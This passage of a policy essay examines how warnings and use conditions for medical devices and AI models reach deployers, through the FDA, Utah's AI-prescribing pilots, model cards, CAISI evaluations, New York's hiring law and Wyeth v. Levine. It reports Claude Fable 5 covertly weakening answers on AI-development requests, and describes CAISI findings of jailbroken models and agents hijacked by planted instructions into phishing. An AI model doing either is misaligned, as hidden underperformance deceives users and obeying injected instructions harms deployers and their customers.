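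The intended-use statement binds the manufacturer, which generally needs a new authorisation to sell the device for a different purpose. Doctors can usually still use the device off-label, as they can with a drug.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can get software updates approved in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application for each one, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr. A plan might, for example, allow retraining on images from more hospitals if accuracy stays above a set level, but not an extension from adults to children. These plans keep the authorisation up to date when the manufacturer changes the tool, but they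 do not cover changes a hospital makes, such as which patients it uses the tool on.

The FDA set specific limits on the use of IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, when it authorised the device in 2018. The device screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It is for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the disease, and it works with one camera, the Topcon NW400. Clinics should not use it on pregnant patients or on people who have had certain eye treatments. Within these limits, the device can make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the images. Patients with a positive result should see an eye specialist.

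The software can reject a blurred photograph, but it cannot detect pregnancy from a photograph, so clinic staff have to apply the limit on pregnant patients themselves. They also have to arrange the visit to the specialist.

The limits on patients matter because they affect what a positive result means. In the trial behind the authorisation, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of patients with the disease and 89.5% of those without it. If 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have the disease, the share of positive results that are correct is

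0.874 × 200 ÷ (0.874 × 200 + 0.105 × 800) = 68%

If only 100 have it, the share falls to

0.874 × 100 ÷ (0.874 × 100 + 0.105 × 900) = 48%

The device is equally accurate in both clinics by the measures on its label, but most of its positive results in the second clinic are false alarms. A hospital therefore has to test a tool on its own patients to know how well it will work there.

### How many hospitals test their models

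Nong and colleagues (2025), in a study in the journal *Health Affairs*, found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had tested them for bias. As a share of all US hospitals, the users that had not done these tests were

0.65 × (1 − 0.61) = 25% for accuracy  
0.65 × (1 − 0.44) = 36% for bias

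About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore relying on models whose accuracy they had not checked locally.

Of the hospitals that used models, 79% got at least some from their electronic health records supplier. Hospitals were more likely to test models if they developed their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Paige Nong, the lead author, warned of a growing digital divide between hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. A hospital without data scientists faces a higher cost (c in the rule for heeding a caveat) for the same test. It may also need the test more, because its patients may differ more from those the developer studied.

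The study is only indirect evidence about FDA conditions because, as MedTech Dive points out, it did not show how many of the models were medical devices. Among hospitals with models, 92% used them to predict the health of inpatients, the most common use, and 51% used them for scheduling, which normally needs no FDA authorisation. The study therefore can't show how often hospitals use authorised devices outside their intended use, and there is little direct evidence on that question.

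More recent figures are somewhat better. ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Most of these hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and bias, and most monitored or re-evaluated them after installation. But the hospitals reported this themselves, and a hospital that checked one model once could count as having evaluated its models. The fastest-growing uses were billing and scheduling, where hospitals usually have no intended-use statement to follow.

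### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that recalls of AI devices were uncommon but tended to come soon after clearance, and mostly involved products without clinical validation. MedTech Dive reported that 60 of the 950 devices in the study (6%) had been recalled, some more than once. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors.

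About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This figure probably overstates how much the risk falls with age, because many AI devices are new. A device that the FDA authorised in early 2024 could not have reached its third year by the end of the study. The association between recalls and missing clinical validation is more informative, though it doesn't prove that a trial would have prevented them. Devices that manufacturers tested on patients may also have been better in other ways.

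TechTarget adds that most of the recalled devices came from publicly traded companies. These companies may have more devices in use, so more users could notice a fault.

Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told Healthcare Brew that users need to understand the difference between reported and real-world performance. The article also cites a 2025 review that found AI programs often perform worse in varied clinical settings, even when strong evidence supported them before release. Hospitals therefore have the most reason to monitor a device in its first year, especially if nobody tested it on patients beforehand. An FDA authorisation could lead a hospital to monitor a device less if the hospital takes it as proof that the device was already tested on patients.

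### A label for predictive tools

The Biden administration tried to give hospitals better information through a rule on health-records software. Suppliers that wanted federal certification had to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools in their software, such as a tool's purpose, the data used to train it, its test results and the uses the developer cautions against. ASTP/ONC calls these the AI "model card" requirements, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Healthcare Dive reports that the administration introduced the rule in 2023 and that it took effect at the start of 2025. Certification is voluntary, but certified software can qualify for incentives in federal programmes.

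The rule binds the supplier, but hospitals and doctors can ignore the information. It also covers only tools that come as part of certified software, and many hospitals use others. Among hospitals in Nong and colleagues' study that had models, 59% used some from other outside companies, and a little over half had developed their own.

On December 22, 2025, the Trump administration released a proposal to cut back the certification programme. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC, 2025) would remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would remove the model card requirements entirely. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

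It is unclear how many people read the labels, and the fact that nobody has shown them to be useful is weak evidence that the labels failed. The rule had been in force for less than a year, hardly enough time for hospitals to change how they buy software and for researchers to measure the results. Clinical usefulness may also be the wrong test, because a doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to read a description of training data, while a hospital committee might read it once before buying a tool for thousands of patients. Suppliers could record how often anyone opens the labels, and researchers could study whether hospitals that read them test or reject more models.

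If the requirement disappears, large hospitals could still demand the same information in their contracts. Small hospitals have less bargaining power and are less likely to test the tools themselves, so the loss would mainly affect them.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescribing

Utah has tried a stricter approach with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes topical acne treatments such as creams. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for the company for 12 months. Nolla may offer only the services in its approved proposal and must follow the safety protocol attached to the contract. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

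The AI chooses from approved treatments using facial photographs and structured medical information. Certain facts about a patient trigger a "hard stop", which blocks the prescription or passes the case to a human. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists stops for patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the drug. The AI may not prescribe oral drugs, including isotretinoin. The pregnancy stop presumably relies on what the patient reports, since a photograph of a face can't reveal a pregnancy.

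Human review loosens in three stages in Utah's pilot of AI that issues initial prescriptions, but published accounts disagree on the details. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology gives a similar account, but the state describes more doctors at the start and less frequent checks later.

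| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two independent doctors approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily | Doctors review the AI's decisions weekly |
| 3 | A doctor reviews a sample each week | Doctors audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every adverse event or disagreement |

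In addition to the number of patients, the state requires doctors to agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases, with no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases", before Nolla can apply to leave the first stage. If that stage really is limited to 100 patients, each would need several prescriptions to produce hundreds of cases. The state's account gives no separate threshold for entering the third stage.

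### How much evidence the thresholds require

Meeting the 95% rule is much stronger evidence when a trial has more cases. If doctors would agree with the AI only 92% of the time in the long run, it would still reach 95% by luck in about 18% of trials with 100 cases, but in only about 3% of trials with 300.

Similarly, if the AI misses no hard stops in n relevant cases, the true rate of misses could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

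1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool has no observed failures, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 3.0% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. Only patients who should trigger a stop count as cases, and there may be few of them among the first 100 patients. Seeing no failures in that group would therefore be weak evidence about rare failures.

A high agreement rate may also overstate the AI's accuracy, because a doctor who sees its suggestion may accept it as reasonable without considering what they would have prescribed on their own. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, just above the threshold. Its chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. This gives the company some influence over the evidence used to decide whether it can advance. The state tries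 to counter this by having outside auditors check anonymised decision records.

By the third stage, doctors would be slow to find rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 prescriptions and doctors reviewed a random 10%, they would find one such mistake per 10,000 prescriptions on average. Complaints from patients or pharmacists might reveal problems sooner.

### Who can stop the pilot

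Utah's AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but granting or amending one also requires the signature of the state's Division of Professional Licensing. If Nolla misses a benchmark, it stays at its current stage. Nolla must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to approving every prescription. This safeguard works only if the company discovers and reports the event.

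The Utah Medical Board has less power because its role is still only advisory. It raised concerns about an earlier pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to refill prescriptions. In *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. The board now has a working group that reviews proposals.

The federal government could also intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also said the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The Utah office says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

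The staged design gives Nolla a reason to produce evidence quickly. Bruce reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. If two doctors each spend two minutes on a prescription and their time costs $150 an hour, an invented but plausible figure, the review costs $10:

2 × (2 ÷ 60) × $150 = $10

Nolla would therefore probably lose money on many patients until it reached the second stage, whereas drug makers with accelerated approval can profit from delaying their trials. Utah's approval also expires unless the office renews it, which it can do twice, for up to 12 months each time. But this financial and time pressure also gives Nolla a reason to choose agreeable reviewers or interpret borderline cases in its own favour.

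Under the conditions, Nolla may not suggest that the state endorses its product, and the agreement states that it is not an approval of the company's AI. News reports nevertheless described Nolla as having received "regulatory approval", which may lead customers to assume the state has found the product safe, when it has only agreed to test it under supervision. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude liability for physical or medical harm, and the company must have insurance that covers the AI or be able to pay claims itself.

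### What the pilots have found so far

Nolla's pilot began in October 2026, and the state has published safeguards and thresholds for it but no results. Doctronic's earlier pilot gives some idea of what to expect. There, a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and doctors then check a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

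The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic was still in the first phase after about three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases in which doctors disagreed with its AI as minor to moderate risk at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that deliberate manipulation could exploit, but the office judged harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

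The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That comparison is a better standard than a fixed 95%, because doctors often differ over treatment. The slides also describe the system as generally overcautious, which is safer for patients but gives doctors more cases to handle.

The state has also tightened Doctronic's conditions. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250, so a good record with one group cannot make up for a lack of evidence about another. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list the AI may renew. These changes show that a regulator can revise conditions during a pilot, but they provide no evidence yet on whether it is safe to reduce human review.

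Two more pilots are due to start, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy. All three newly announced pilots, including Nolla's, could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). Utah has also contracted with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back, according to *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (KPCW, 2026).

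### Narrow tools in a regulated profession

Utah can supervise Nolla closely because the AI does one narrow task. Doctors can list the suitable acne treatments and the patients who should not receive them, and judge each prescription soon after the AI writes it. A company that uses a general-purpose model to draft contracts, answer customers and write software has no single agreement rate to measure. A regulator could set a rate for one use, such as deciding insurance claims, but each use would need its own test.

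Every prescription in the Utah pilots also carries the name of a licensed doctor. Most companies that use AI have no equivalent, and they will probably test their models even less than hospitals do unless someone requires testing.

Nolla both develops and deploys its system, so the state can impose every condition on one company and withdraw its permission if it fails to comply. A frontier developer may have thousands of business customers. Either the developer would have to pass each condition on to them and check whether they followed it, or the regulator would have to supervise them directly.

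## Model cards, licences and official warnings about AI models

Frontier developers give business customers most caveats in documents. A model card describes a model, its tests and its intended uses, often in a few hundred words. A system card is a much longer report on a model's abilities and safety. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model, and a licence sets the terms on which they may copy and adapt it. These terms may help the developer in court if a customer breaks them.

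A caveat in one of these documents affects a product only if the developer writes it, the engineer choosing a model finds it, and the engineer's company passes it on to whoever builds or buys the finished product. Researchers have measured how often developers write caveats and how often those caveats reappear in applications, but they know much less about whether engineers read them.

### What developers write

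Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, as it stood in October 2022. Of its 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card (43%), and these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Using a keyword search, the researchers found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards but a section on limitations in only 17.4%. The share of all models with a documented limitation was therefore about

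0.43 × 17.4% ≈ 7%

Engineers mostly choose popular models, whose cards were better. Of the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section. The search may also have missed warnings that developers put elsewhere in a card.

More recently, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60 of 100 Hugging Face model cards covered out-of-scope uses, meaning uses the model is not meant for. Practice may have improved since 2022, but the two studies chose and scored their cards differently, so comparing their results is a poor way to measure progress.

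Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team tracked downloads over the three weeks before and after, and compared them with downloads of 92 similar models. Weekly downloads rose by 29.0% for 16 of the models, while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the other 26 rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday obscured an effect in the larger group.

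Even a clear result would have shown only that good cards attract users. Suppose 100 companies use a model, and a new card warns against medical use. If 10 of them, all hospitals, stop using the model but 20 other companies start because the instructions are clearer, the total rises to 110 even though the warning worked. To test the warning's effect, researchers would have to record what people use the model for.

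### How licence terms disappear

Some developers write restrictions on use into a model's licence, such as a ban on surveillance or generating misinformation. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced what happens to these terms when programmers build a model into an application. They searched GitHub, a website for sharing software, for about 9,000 popular models, and checked that the code ran the model rather than just mentioning it. They then compared the model's licence with the application's.

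| Type of model licence | Share of links to applications that kept the same type |
|---|---|
| Permissive (almost any use, with credit to the author) | 91.9% |
| Copyleft (adaptations must stay open) | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| AI-specific, often with limits on use | 0.4% |

By the researchers' reckoning, 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%) broke the model's licence. The result depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Under a compatibility table based on European Commission guidance, the violation rate was only 3.2%. Traditional tables like this one were designed for ordinary software and do not handle AI-specific licences, which account for most of the violations. Without the 110,701 violations that the researchers list for those licences, the rate falls to

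(128,568 − 110,701) ÷ 362,424 ≈ 5%

Jewitt and colleagues interpret AI-specific licences as commonly requiring an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. A programmer who omits those terms may still obey the restrictions in them, such as a ban on surveillance. The omission does harm when another company adopts the application, because that company sees a permissive licence and has no reason to suspect that the model inside it comes with limits.

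Developers often fail to meet even simple licence conditions. Permissive licences require users to do little more than keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, audited 124,278 chains that run from a dataset through a model to an application. They found that 95.8% of permissively labelled models lacked the licence text. When a model came with complete documents, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept its notice.

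Following these terms takes only the few minutes needed to copy a file, so the effort involved (c in the rule for heeding a caveat) can't explain the failure. Programmers probably expect nobody to check, and many have nothing to copy because the model's developer left the text out. Custom seems to matter too, since software developers have long had conventions and tools for including licences with their code. In the same audit, 74.2% of the applications on GitHub supplied a full licence and copyright notice for their own code, compared with 3.2% of the models on Hugging Face.

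Both audits cover openly shared software, much of it from individuals or small teams. Large companies with legal departments may do better, but the results don't measure how much. A lost document also matters less when the developer hosts the model and can block forbidden uses.

### One paragraph in Fable 5's system card

Anthropic published a 319-page system card with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In one paragraph, the company disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker answers, without telling users, when it detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity and biology did notify users.

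Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers objected within hours. Critics argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user it won't. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect 0.03% of traffic, but customers could not tell which answers were affected. A company sending 100,000 requests could expect 30 weakened answers if its work was typical, and many more if it trained AI models. The company might then discard a good method because Fable 5 had provided a poor version of it.

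By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible. The disclosure therefore affected the developer rather than the companies using its model. A few specialists read the card, publicised the paragraph and embarrassed Anthropic. This worked because the limit affected AI researchers, the people most likely to read a system card closely. A paragraph about insurance claims might have gone unnoticed for months.

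Publishing the limit put it on record but did not notify most of the people it affected. A message shown during use reaches the user who needs it, although a company that runs the model inside its own software must still pass the message to someone who can act on it. How deployers would have responded is unknown, because export controls took Fable 5 off the market two days after the reversal.

### Official warnings about Chinese models

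Governments also publish warnings about AI models. CAISI, the US government's testing body, evaluates Chinese models but cannot ban companies from using them, so its evaluations resemble FDA safety advisories.

In September 2025 CAISI, part of NIST, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests made with a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist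 Party narratives as the American models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

According to the same announcement, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That growth came before the warning, so it cannot show that companies ignored it. House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) reports an estimate, from a letter by two House committee chairmen, that Chinese models grew from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. This estimate cannot show that companies ignored the warning either, because only the last three months of that period followed it.

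Later figures show that use remained high. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model website over roughly the year to November 2026, according to the House committees' findings as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *House Committees Say Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor Maker Anysphere Use Chinese Open-Weight* (2026). The share might have been even higher without the warning. A researcher could test this by comparing downloads of DeepSeek's models with those of Chinese models CAISI had not tested, but Lutnick's attack on "foreign AI" may have discouraged the use of both.

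CAISI's later assessments gave companies reasons both to use Chinese models and to be cautious about them. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* puts the model's overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

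NIST reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, but that it appeared harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. A company that had read only the DeepSeek evaluation would have had an outdated view of Chinese models. Drug warnings also become outdated, as varenicline's did, but this usually takes years.

### What companies did and why

The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating American companies that use Chinese models, and their chairmen published the results in November 2026. The committees obtained documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. American companies may legally use these models, although some government departments ban them.

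Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

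The committees chose these three companies because they use Chinese models, so the cases can't show how many other companies decided against those models. They are more useful for understanding why some companies went ahead. In a letter to DoorDash, reproduced in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged four reasons: competitive performance, lower cost, greater customisation and less reliance on a few suppliers.

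Price is the reason companies state most openly. Airbnb said it preferred Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". But CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Both claims may be true, because CAISI compared costs across 13 general benchmarks, while a company with one repetitive task can adapt a small model and run it cheaply on its own servers. Prices and models had also changed by the time of the House investigation.

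For a task such as summarising support calls, being six or eight months behind the frontier may hardly matter, because the model does not need to be the best at mathematics. Being able to train the model on the company's own records matters more. Such training also makes an official test of the original model less informative.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that when a company hosts an open-weight model itself, no data flows back to the developer and the developer can't shut the model down. After the suspension of Fable 5, any company that had depended on Anthropic would have seen more value in this protection from a shutdown.

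Self-hosting also answers some of the official concerns but not others.

| Official concern | Who would bear most of the harm | Does hosting the model in the United States help? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data could reach China | The company's customers | Yes, substantially |
| Attackers could hijack an AI agent | The company and its customers | No, though the company can limit what the agent may do |
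| The model repeats Communist Party narratives | People who ask it about politics | No, though this matters little in a tool that summarises calls |
| Hackers could use the model for attacks | Other organisations | No, because hackers can download it themselves |
| Chinese developers copied American models, and the country could become dependent on them | American developers and national security | No |

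The House committees agreed that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. A company that chose domestic servers because of this risk acted on the warning while keeping the product. If it also decided that hijacking was no threat because its model could only write summaries, it had concluded that the hijacking warning did not apply.

That conclusion can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. If the company connects the same model to its email system, a planted instruction could do serious damage. A company that had assessed the risk would know to test for this, but one that never read the warning would not. Regulators should respond differently to the two, perhaps by giving the first better information about which uses are dangerous and requiring the second to carry out an assessment.

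It is harder for an advisory warning to work in the last two rows of the table, because most of the harm would fall on others and s, the deployer's share of the loss, is close to zero. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to ignore security "as always" to cut costs. He is probably right about harms to the country as a whole, though Airbnb's use of American servers suggests that companies do not always ignore security.

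The chairmen draw a similar lesson from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. A House committee warned in 2012 that their products threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen do not estimate how many carriers the warning deterred, but it did not prevent widespread use, and taxpayers eventually bore more of the removal cost than the companies that had chosen the equipment.

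Some companies could not have followed a warning about a model because they did not know they were using it. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A customer with a policy against Chinese models could therefore have been breaking it unknowingly. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. They also propose barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, which would make the warning a binding condition for those uses.

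### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has given deployers their own legal duties. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, an employer that uses certain software to screen job candidates must hire an independent auditor each year to test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the software. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

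For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). But the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Outsiders can't see whether an employer does any of these, so the share of covered employers that posted the required audit could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 391, to 100%, if it covered only those 18. The paper calls this problem "null compliance", because a missing report could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply to it.

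The definition also gives employers an easy way to avoid the duty. A company can keep the software and state that a recruiter gives its score no more weight than the interview, even if the recruiter follows the score almost every time. Like the doctors' statements in the fentanyl programme, this claim is difficult to check.

City officials did little to find out. The state comptroller audited enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem, while the auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

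If all 17 were real violations, the department detected about 6% of them. Even if it had then imposed the maximum fine every time, the expected penalty, q·F, would have been only

(1 ÷ 17) × $1,500 ≈ $88 per day

and employers that posted no audit at all were not part of this review. An employer that complied imperfectly was therefore easier to catch than one that did nothing.

Posting an audit doesn't guarantee much either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers are also allowed to leave out some past data if they disclose the omission. The department has since accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the software where appropriate and better handling of complaints. If more employers start posting audits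 after these changes, weak enforcement was part of the reason for the low numbers, but if they don't, the definition is the more likely cause.

### The European duty to follow instructions

The European Union's AI Act goes further by making a developer's instructions binding on the deployer. This duty applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the human oversight it needs. Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to follow those instructions. They must also assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk even when used as instructed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide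 turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

This duty means that a bank could no longer treat a warning in the instructions as optional. The bank also could not easily avoid the duty by choosing a general-purpose system that nobody had sold for hiring, because if it used that system for a high-risk purpose, it would take on the developer's legal obligations for it.

How well the duty works depends on the instructions, however. A developer that wants to avoid blame could list so many prohibited uses and precautions that no customer could follow them all. It could also write "ensure appropriate human review" without stating who should review what. An inspector would then struggle to tell whether the bank had complied.

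The EU postponed the rules in July 2026, so none of this has been tested in practice. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law start on August 2, 2028. The eight-month gap gives researchers a comparison that the New York law lacked. If companies with hiring systems begin documenting human review in early 2028 while makers and users of comparable product systems do not, the legal duty is a likely cause. Researchers would have to start collecting data before December 2027 and allow for companies that prepare early.

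## Wyeth v. Levine: who pays when a warning is ignored

Inspectors usually won't check whether an American company follows a warning about an AI model. But if the company ignores the warning and someone gets hurt, a court may have to divide the damages between the company and the developer who wrote the warning. Courts have long settled such disputes about drugs, most famously in *Wyeth v. Levine*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2009.

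### The injection

On April 7, 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. The clinic injected a painkiller and Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, into a muscle. The injections did not help, and she returned the same day. This time a physician assistant injected Phenergan directly into a vein, a method known as IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused irreversible gangrene, and doctors amputated Levine's right hand and then her forearm.

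The clinic could have used an IV drip, in which the drug flows slowly from a hanging bag of saline. The saline does not flow properly if the needle has missed the vein, so staff notice the mistake early. Trial evidence showed that a drip almost eliminates the danger, while even a careful clinician using IV push will occasionally hit an artery.

The FDA had approved the drug in 1955 and had approved its label several times since. The label warned in capital letters that injection into an artery could cause gangrene. It told clinicians to stop if the patient felt pain. It described injection through the tubing of a working infusion as "usually preferable" but did not tell clinicians to avoid IV push. The assistant gave more than the recommended dose and continued after Levine complained of burning. The assistant testified that hitting an artery "never crossed [her] mind".

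Levine settled with the health centre and its clinicians for an undisclosed sum. Her doctor admitted responsibility in a letter, and both he and the assistant testified for her against Wyeth. The jury found that Wyeth had been negligent and that the label's warnings were inadequate. It awarded $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for the settlement. The health centre's mistakes therefore did not release Wyeth from liability.

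### Whom the manufacturer has to warn

Under American product law, a manufacturer must warn about dangers it knows or should know about. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a prescription drug owes this warning to the prescriber, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. Wyeth therefore had to give Levine's clinic an adequate label, but did not have to warn Levine herself. If the label had been adequate, Wyeth would generally have owed her nothing, even if nobody at the clinic had read it.

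In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to let a manufacturer rely fully on the doctrine because it had advertised a contraceptive directly to patients. An AI developer that promotes its model to the public might meet the same objection.

Most AI deployers are not doctors, so a broader California rule may fit them better. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the state's supreme court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn by warning a business customer, or by selling to one that already knows of the danger. In either case, the supplier must also have good reason to rely on the customer to warn the people at risk. A developer that sees a customer breaking its conditions every day would struggle to show that it had good reason to rely on that customer.

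### Would a better warning have helped?

A claimant must also show that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in Levine's case, doubted that another warning would have done so, because by his count the physician assistant had already disregarded at least six.

The jury disagreed, and Wyeth no longer contested the point by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. The jury's view is reasonable because the missing warning would have differed in kind from the existing ones, which mostly described a danger that each clinician had to remember while treating a patient. A clinic can build an instruction to use a drip into its routine, so even a tired assistant who hasn't read the label can follow it.

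Many states make this step easier for claimants by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning. Manufacturers can rebut the presumption with evidence that the prescriber never read the label. Pfizer won *Motus v. Pfizer*, a suit over a suicide, partly because the doctor had not read the drug's warnings before prescribing the antidepressant Zoloft. A manufacturer therefore faces less legal risk from a badly written label when fewer prescribers read it, which weakens its incentive to write a good one.

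### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Wyeth's main defence was preemption, the rule that federal law can displace claims under state law. Congress sometimes writes preemption into a statute. Otherwise, a company can argue that it could not obey both federal and state law, or that the lawsuit would obstruct what Congress intended. Wyeth made both arguments and lost by six votes to three.

On the first argument, the US Supreme Court pointed to an FDA rule that lets a manufacturer strengthen a warning while the agency is still reviewing the change. Levine had evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, which Wyeth could have analysed and used to justify a stronger warning. Without "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected such a warning, the Court would not accept that Wyeth had been unable to add one.

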